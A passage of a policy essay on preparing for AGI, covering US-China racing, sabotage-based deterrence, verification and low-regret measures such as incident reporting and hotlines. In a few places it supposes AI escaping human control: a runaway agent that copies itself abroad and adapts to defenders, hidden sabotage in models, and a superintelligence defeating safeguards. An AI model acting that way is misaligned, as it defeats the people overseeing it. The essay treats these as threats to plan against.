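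If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, a rational Chinese government would try to interfere before the project succeeded. It could steal the results, which would remove the American lead, or attack the data centres, which could start a war. Better American secrecy would make theft harder and an attack more tempting. If the project survived, its makers would have rushed to build a system that could overpower any army, including their own, and they might lose control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same power over other Americans, and could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

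Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

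Much depends on valuing winning alone at 2. A president who expected to keep control of superintelligence and avoid being attacked might value it at 9, and would then need to be more than 50% confident in China's restraint to hold back. If the value were above 10, no assurance would be enough, because racing would be better whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman think racing is too dangerous for winning alone to be worth so much, but officials who want a crash programme presumably disagree.

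The main objection to their proposal is that neither side could verify the other's compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium for this reason and because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail, but think a treaty limited to superintelligence could work, since such a project would need data centres large enough to be visible by satellite. But companies also build very large data centres to serve ordinary customers, and Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training would make a secret project easier to hide.

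### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also think superintelligence could be decisive and reject a crash programme, but they rely on threats instead of trust. Only two months earlier, Wang, one of the three, had taken out the advertisement telling Trump to win "the AI War". The three describe the Commission's proposal as a desert compound that Chinese satellites would easily find, and they say Beijing would not wait for the United States to finish it. This description is harsher than the Commission's text, which mentions no compound and seems to call for several contractors. Still, if three well-informed Americans read the recommendation as a bid for world dominance, Chinese officials might too.

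Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would disrupt the project. It would start with spying, then turn to hidden sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data. If this failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since every government would expect this response, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, because sabotage is much easier than defence. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack and to build data centres far from cities.

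Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to resist hackers and insiders, a missile strike would be the only threat left, and peace would depend on whether a government was willing to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's computers. In a later paper with Matthew Rendall, they find it hard to imagine either country doing this over a project that looked harmless, but think it more likely if one side's AI were obviously improving itself very quickly.

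A training run that might produce superintelligence can look much like one for next year's chatbot, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A government could attack the wrong project or wait too long to attack the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states can distinguish the two kinds of run. Their proposal therefore depends on some of the same verification that they object a moratorium lacks. They could answer that the threat of sabotage would force a rival to admit inspectors, and that spies could fill the gaps, but this arrangement would be tense, and a computer fault might look like the start of an attack.

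### Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts the premise these plans share. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, he argues that AGI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm China safely, an American AGI would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at the first attempt, in an operation nobody could rehearse. China could respond by using decoys, moving its weapons at random and cutting its communications off from outside networks. If missile defence became perfect, China could smuggle small bombs into American cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon therefore sees no sudden leap in military power that would justify panic or a costly arms race.

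He accepts that AGI could greatly strengthen a country's economy and its conventional forces. His argument also applies only to countries that can retaliate, so it offers little reassurance to Taiwan. He takes no position on AI that escapes human control. Rendall and colleagues accuse him of discounting superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, and point out that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. That is a fair reply about accidents, but it is less effective against his case on deterrence, because each of his countermeasures is fairly simple and a superintelligence would have to defeat all of them.

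Even if Fearon is right, governments may act on the opposite belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. If Chinese leaders believed that an American AGI could disarm them, they might attack to prevent something that was never possible. An American official who says that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world makes that belief more likely, whether or not the claim is true.

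### Two races

Beall thinks the United States can compete with China without racing to superintelligence. He distinguishes a race for economic and military strength from a race towards AI that people may be unable to control. He wants America to win the first through faster military adoption of AI and tighter export controls. In his view, the second endangers every country and "cannot be won with China—only survived," so he wants a treaty with Beijing.

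Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a general lead in technology from a project to build superintelligence. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories, but they also want to deter any bid for a monopoly. Software that labels satellite images or predicts when an aircraft needs a new part has little to do with superintelligence, so a government can buy a great deal of it without bringing superintelligence noticeably closer.

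The distinction is harder to maintain at the frontier, because the same chips, models and researchers serve both races. Beall wants to limit China's access to chips, speed up the Golden Dome missile shield and then persuade Beijing that America is open to a treaty. Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that America is trying to keep the best AI for itself while weakening China's ability to retaliate. He also says a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project may become necessary if AGI threatens the constitutional order. He means this as a last resort, but a foreign intelligence service that found the plan might not believe that.

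The most natural boundary for a treaty may be AI that carries out AI research by itself, because this could make progress too fast for people to follow. But commercial companies are already approaching that boundary. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, and Anthropic sells its models to businesses. A treaty that restricted only military laboratories would not cover this work.

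### Is China racing to AGI?

Beijing's main AI policy promotes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. The council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models well short of AGI. Horowitz and Kahn have this policy in mind when they say that China understands the value of adoption better than Washington does.

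Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, reaches a similar view in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted on QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas, including models, computing power, technical standards and robots, and that a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. But Chinese models are already almost as good for everyday work such as translation and routine code, and China could pull ahead in putting AI into factories and selling cheap systems abroad. Kahl expects each country to lead in some areas, with no overall winner.

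China has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it would struggle to win a race that depends on training the largest models. AI Plus is therefore a sensible policy for China whether or not its leaders believe in AGI. The policy is also weaker evidence of their ultimate aims than it seems, since a country short of chips might emphasise applications now and turn to AGI once it had more chips.

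Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, or any obvious sign of a race in what Beijing says or does in public. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. This evidence concerns public behaviour, and a secret programme would leave fewer public signs, though one large enough to catch up with American companies would need chips and electricity that foreign agencies might notice.

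Some evidence does suggest Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence," a phrase that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models startled American investors in early 2025, says it aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as a goal. Some Chinese companies are thus trying to build AGI, while the state puts most of its public effort into spreading the use of existing AI.

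There is little evidence that Beijing reacted to the Commission's proposal. The clearest response came from experts in China Daily, who dismissed it, and China has not cited it as the reason for any programme it has announced. China's premier announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, eight months before the Commission's report, so its launch nine months after the report is weak evidence of a connection. But Congress never funded the proposed crash programme, so Beijing had little to respond to. Its mild response to a recommendation is poor evidence of how it would respond to a project with a budget and a site.

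Washington has not raced consistently either. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States had not fully adopted a racing posture. Kahl sees it as an attempt to earn money and keep China using American technology. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that would help build it.

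### The dispute over pace in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities ..." (quoted in MeriTalk). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also backed a slowdown to give researchers and regulators time to develop stronger safeguards. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. He had already called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement.

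Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected the idea the same day, hours before Xi arrived in the United States. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said. He wanted to preserve American dominance and argued that American companies were ahead and would stay ahead. Trump had already said that China would benefit from American restrictions.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Amodei wanted to slow improvements in the most advanced models. According to MeriTalk, Stanley's examples of the Pentagon's use of AI were faster contracting, better logistics and a chatbot platform with up to two million users a week. The Pentagon could continue these uses with today's models, so in Beall's terms Stanley was defending the first race against a proposal about the second. Calling the other side's approach "unilateral" also leaves out part of what it wanted, since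 Sanders sought an agreement with China and Amodei's essay included global cooperation among its steps.

Stanley's objection still counts against any slowdown that begins before China agrees to one. If American companies paused for a year and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose a lead that might have given it time to work on safety. In the racing model, the leader can be careful only while it is well ahead. Much then depends on the size of the lead, and Stanley weakened his case by insisting that it was secure, because a country that is comfortably ahead is best able to slow down.

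In this dispute, the people most worried about where advanced AI was heading mostly wanted to slow it, while Trump, who wanted to press on, dismissed their fears as part of a "SICK conspiracy". But the expectation of advanced AI has also supported racing. Two years earlier, as Katzke and Futerman note, Amodei had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had been accelerating for most of the year before his essay calling for limits, so his own company was helping to set the pace he wanted to limit. Leading companies have a commercial interest in slowing everyone at once, but the danger may still be real.

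Someone who expects AGI soon can conclude either that America must get there first or that nobody should hurry. The choice seems to depend on whether they think being first would be safe and whether they think China would agree to wait. Preparation can influence both judgements, because officials can learn how dangerous it would be to win from research on controlling AI, and whether mutual restraint is possible from talks with Beijing.

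The United States and China have now agreed to such talks. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), on 25 September, after Trump met Xi, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel is close to what participants in RAND's exercises wanted. It could lower the risk of a crisis (the Δp of the break-even test) if officials on both sides use it to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. But a government can report its accidents promptly and still race, and neither country has announced a limit on how fast its companies may improve their models.

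## Which kinds of preparation survive the objections?

A channel through which Washington and Beijing can explain accidents is one of the easiest preparations to defend, because it costs little more than a few salaries and both governments could use it even if nobody ever built AGI. RAND researchers are looking for other "no regret" investments, which would benefit a society whether or not a new risk appears.

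Officials can judge a measure by its direct cost, its value if AGI does not come, its likely effect on rivals, how easily a later government could reverse it, and whether it also helps with the military AI now in use. The tests about rivals and current military AI respond to the objections that preparation encourages racing and crowds out work on present systems. Reversibility matters to people who fear securitization, because officials rarely give up a secret programme or an emergency power once they depend on it.

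None of these tests requires an estimate of how likely AGI is, which should avoid an objection raised by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that such estimates have no sound basis because AI risk has neither a record of past cases nor a precise model. They recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

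### How the measures work

Government testers try to find out what a model can do before its public release. They might ask it to break into a practice network or explain why a virology experiment failed, then compare the results with a threshold set in advance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues want each threshold tied to a response, so that a company would know which safeguards it had to add. They would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and place some of its staff inside AI companies. Tracking also covers how people use AI after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers neglect this, and that we know remarkably little about how attackers use AI.

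A model's weights are a set of very large files. A company can protect them by letting few employees copy them, limiting how fast data can leave the data centre, and watching for unusual transfers. These precautions do not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from the company's model and doesn't need the files.

A crisis plan sets out who decides, under which law, and whom they must call. Exercises such as RAND's Day After AGI series help officials find what a plan has left out.

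Incident-reporting rules require companies to tell a named office about certain events by a deadline, so that the office can warn others. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would allow 72 hours and would cover models used only internally. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that limits on the European Union's reporting duty could leave incidents like those of 2026 unreported. A deadline counted from discovery would have cut the twelve-week delay in Australia by about five weeks at most, because OpenAI did not learn of the breach until August. For reporting rules to work, companies also have to monitor their agents well enough to detect incidents.

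A hotline gives each government a known contact and a secure line. The one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried text, which translators could check. An AI hotline would also have to carry technical evidence, such as the addresses from which a runaway agent was operating. It would work only if the other government answered, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

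Cyberdefenders increasingly use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. Fist and colleagues propose a three-year effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code and to give operators of critical infrastructure free tools and computing. They would also use AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

Biological defence includes screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. Laboratories can detect a virus that nobody knew to test for by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. Fist and colleagues want the government to spend $80 million a year on such a system.

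Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, argues for factories in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He expects AGI to make good designs plentiful, so the scarce resources would be laboratories, test ranges, production lines, and networks that bring data back from the battlefield. He wants the Pentagon to sign steady contracts for large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons, so that factories stay busy and can switch designs often. He would also build up the capacity to make drones before the software to run them is good enough.

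### How they compare

The table applies the five tests to these measures and to a crash programme. The two dollar figures come from Fist and colleagues, and the other entries are judgements.

| Measure | Direct cost | Value without AGI | Effect on rivals | Ease of reversal | Help with present military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and testing models | $84 million a year or more | High | Small, unless reports of a rival's progress cause haste | Easy | Yes, if the Pentagon shares the results |
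| Securing model weights | Moderate, but very high for fortified sites | High | Small, but larger for fortified sites | Easy for procedures, hard for buildings | Yes |
| Crisis plans and exercises | Low | Moderate | Small, unless they include a state AGI project | Easy | Some |
| Incident reporting | Low | High | Small | Fairly easy | Yes, if it covers military systems |
| Hotline with a rival | Very low | Moderate | Calming | Easy | Yes, after an accident |
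| Cyberdefence | Moderate to high | High | Small | Fairly easy | Yes |
| Biological defence | $80 million a year for early warning alone | High | Small | Fairly easy | Little |
| Manufacturing capacity | Very high | High in a long war | Possibly alarming | Hard | Yes, especially test ranges |
| Crash programme | Very high | Low | Alarming | Hard | Little, and it would compete for chips |

### What both camps recommend

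Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on the prospect of superintelligence. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, and they would rather make society harder to damage than restrict who has the technology. Yet many of the measures they call "no regret" also appeal to people preparing for AGI. These measures include early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

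Fist and colleagues, who take seriously the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research, recommend all of these. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want several of them because they think a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will have no time to build the institutions it needs. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, grants that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is abnormal, it is even more dangerous for a country to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

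When people who expect such different futures agree on a measure, the case for it probably does not depend on one forecast. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the measure works, since they could all be wrong about what a warning system would achieve. They also want different information. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose how far they have automated their own research, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to know more about how people use AI and what goes wrong. One office could collect both kinds, though a small office might have time to analyse only one.

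The two camps disagree most about whether to keep powerful AI in few hands. Fist and colleagues count tighter chip controls on China among their low-regret measures. They estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that stricter controls could raise the ratio to well over a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a country that relies on restricting access to AI will be badly exposed when the restrictions fail. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts chip controls as a modest measure but argues that they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are only months behind the best ones.

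Chip controls also do badly on the test about rivals, because their purpose is to hold China back. Fist and colleagues judge their proposals by five criteria of their own, including low cost and a low risk of misuse, but none concerns how China might respond. They argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour a doubtful kind of preparation. They support competition and the open release of models, which would let more people build defences, but they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would be difficult once a model's weights were public.

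### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson offers an argument for resilience that may appeal to officials who care mainly about competing with China. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways that designers cannot foresee. If AI agents make such accidents common, the country that gains most will be the one with the largest benefit once the damage is subtracted, which need not be the country that got advanced AI first.

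Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower than the leader's and who eventually overtakes it. How long that takes depends on how much damage AI does. Suppose advanced AI is worth $100 billion a year to each of two countries, and the second gets it two years late. If accidents cost the leader $90 billion a year, it keeps $10 billion a year and the more careful follower keeps $14.5 billion, so the follower's total gains catch up about six and a half years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, the two keep $80 billion and $81 billion, and catching up takes 162 years. Resilience can therefore decide the contest only where AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more. Where AI does less harm, resilience is still worth having because accidents are expensive.

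Many of Jackson's measures would suit the AI that armed forces use now. An organisation can limit how many orders a purchasing agent may place in an hour, record which agent did what, and install a switch that stops one agent without shutting down the whole data centre. It can also keep a manual way of doing the work, though this costs more than the other precautions because someone has to maintain the older equipment and stay in practice with it. Companies may underinvest in these precautions if they expect accidents at less careful organisations to spread to them anyway, which gives governments a reason to set common standards.

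### Protecting data centres without alarming a rival

Resilience is harder to judge when it protects the AI industry itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than win the race or slow it. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that can withstand disruption, as well as the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A president who thought the country could survive coming second would have less reason to rush, and a rival would have less to gain by attacking.

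Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a similar plan in more detail. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many uneven steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the other. He suggests that the United States disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI industry, and formally commit not to attack China's AI projects. He thinks the Cold War remained stable because each side knew it could retaliate after any attack, and that threats to sabotage a rival's data centres would undo that stability.

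Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, fear that fortifying data centres would make a project look unstoppable. The Cold War comparison with missile submarines only partly addresses this concern, because a submarine did little besides protect a country's ability to retaliate. A hardened data centre might hold hospital records or a training run for superintelligence, and Chinese planners could not easily tell which.

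Concealment is harder to defend because it makes agreements harder to verify. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres abroad. They also want research into chips and power meters that could show what a declared data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Funding them would be cheap, and their work could make a future treaty possible. But if the United States hid its own data centres, it could hardly expect China to declare all of its own.

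The case for securing model weights therefore depends on the method. Limiting copying and improving monitoring are cheap and alarm nobody, while a fortified site is expensive, visible to satellites and hard to abandon. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months. Preventing a theft would protect a fairly short lead, though those months might be enough to patch the software that a stolen model would otherwise be used to attack.

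Backup systems for power and water are less ambiguous, but even civil defence can worry a rival. In the 1970s some American analysts took the Soviet civil-defence programme as a sign that Moscow thought it could survive a nuclear war.

### Factories, test ranges and networks

Test ranges are the most convincing part of Lavelle's proposal. The Pentagon needs to test the drones and targeting software it has now, and it could later use the same ranges to test whatever AGI designed. But GAO found that the Pentagon's testing office had too few staff for its programmes, so new ranges would achieve little unless the department also hired testers.

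Flexible factories would be useful in any long war, but steady production contracts are hard to end once jobs depend on them, and China would notice a fast-growing drone fleet. Building hardware before its software is ready is also risky. If AGI soon produced much better designs, the stored drones would be obsolete, and if good software never arrived, they would be of limited use. Lavelle's preference for cheap, short-lived weapons reduces the loss from obsolescence but helps less if the software never arrives.

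He also wants satellite links to carry data from any flight, patrol or submarine mission to an American data centre within seconds. Jackson's approach would require more caution, because he wants breaks between systems to stop one agent's mistakes from spreading. A network that reached every weapon would give a runaway agent or a Chinese hacker more to attack. The Pentagon could reduce this danger with one-way links that let data out of a weapon but let no commands in, though it would then need another way to update the weapon's software.

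### Whether any measure is free of regret

Even a cheap and useful measure needs staff. Fist and Khan's organisation, the Institute for Progress, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have 184. Some might come from the Pentagon office that has already failed to fill its posts on responsible AI. The expansion could help the Pentagon if the center tested commercial models for the whole government, leaving military specialists free to test weapons. Fist and colleagues want the center to be the government's main source of AI expertise, but Congress would have to ensure that the armed forces could use its work.

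Small measures can also grow. Fist and colleagues call $84 million a minimum, and they suggest that a pilot project to find hidden sabotage in AI models could become a large national-security programme. Expanded government powers may matter more than larger budgets. Under their plan, if a model crossed a risk threshold, the government would consider getting companies to move researchers and computing away from automated AI research. A testing office set up to inform officials could therefore become the first step towards the government directing the industry.

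Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of escalation wherever a government tries to keep a capability from spreading, because each new model creates another demand for control. They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls, proposals for back doors and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials undid most of these measures, so even strong measures can be reversible. But companies and users were subject to the restrictions until then.

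Some arguments for modest preparation set no limit on how much to prepare. Winter and Bullock want measures that place negligible burdens on companies, but they also reason that if an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution may be near, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. The same reasoning could be used to defend a crash programme. The break-even calculation suggests more restraint, since a small side effect can outweigh a small improvement. Congress could give each measure a spending cap and an expiry date, as it gave the Steering Committee, and require a separate vote before an office that collects information gains power to give orders.

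These measures could also be too weak. Better software and more respirators would limit many accidents and attacks, but they might do little against a superintelligence that was working to defeat them. Jackson's four scenarios all stop short of human extinction, and RAND is still asking which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain such a system. If Mazarr is right that advanced AI will arrive gradually, governments can strengthen their defences as they learn. If it arrives in a sudden leap, a government might have good reason to regret not taking stronger measures, even if it had no reason to regret the modest ones it took. But most stronger measures alarm rivals or are hard to undo, so a government cannot remove this risk by adding them to the list.

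### What the word "AGI" adds

Most of the measures that do well in the table can be justified without AGI. Sewage sampling is worthwhile because of natural diseases, and hospitals need secure software because criminals already attack them. Justifying these measures by AGI could even lead officials to choose worse ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be highly counterproductive to redefine existing dangers as AI risks and then favour remedies specific to AI. An official who treats bioterrorism as an AI problem may pay for a better chatbot filter and neglect the screening of DNA orders.

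Proponents can point out that the ordinary reasons have not been enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and they would welcome any urgency AI added. In their 2026 essay, they blame slow politics, because resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. However, a resilience measure justified by AGI would face the same obstacles. Fear of AGI might speed up the funding, or it might make a quick restriction more tempting.

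The proponents' case is better for plans that nobody would write without AGI in mind. An ordinary plan for responding to a cyberattack assumes a human attacker who wants something and whom the government can threaten or arrest. It would not cover an AI that copied itself abroad, changed its methods as defenders responded, and could be stopped only with Beijing's help. Nor would it settle who should check a company's claim to have built a million artificial programmers, or whether the president could lawfully order that company to stop. Mitre and Predd have such gaps in mind when they warn against having no ideas ready for AGI's arrival.

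If these plans rely on triggers that officials can verify, nobody has to decide what counts as AGI. Planners may still need the term at the start to get permission to consider events that sound far-fetched. The finished plan doesn't need it, and the officer using the plan will find it easier to follow without the term.
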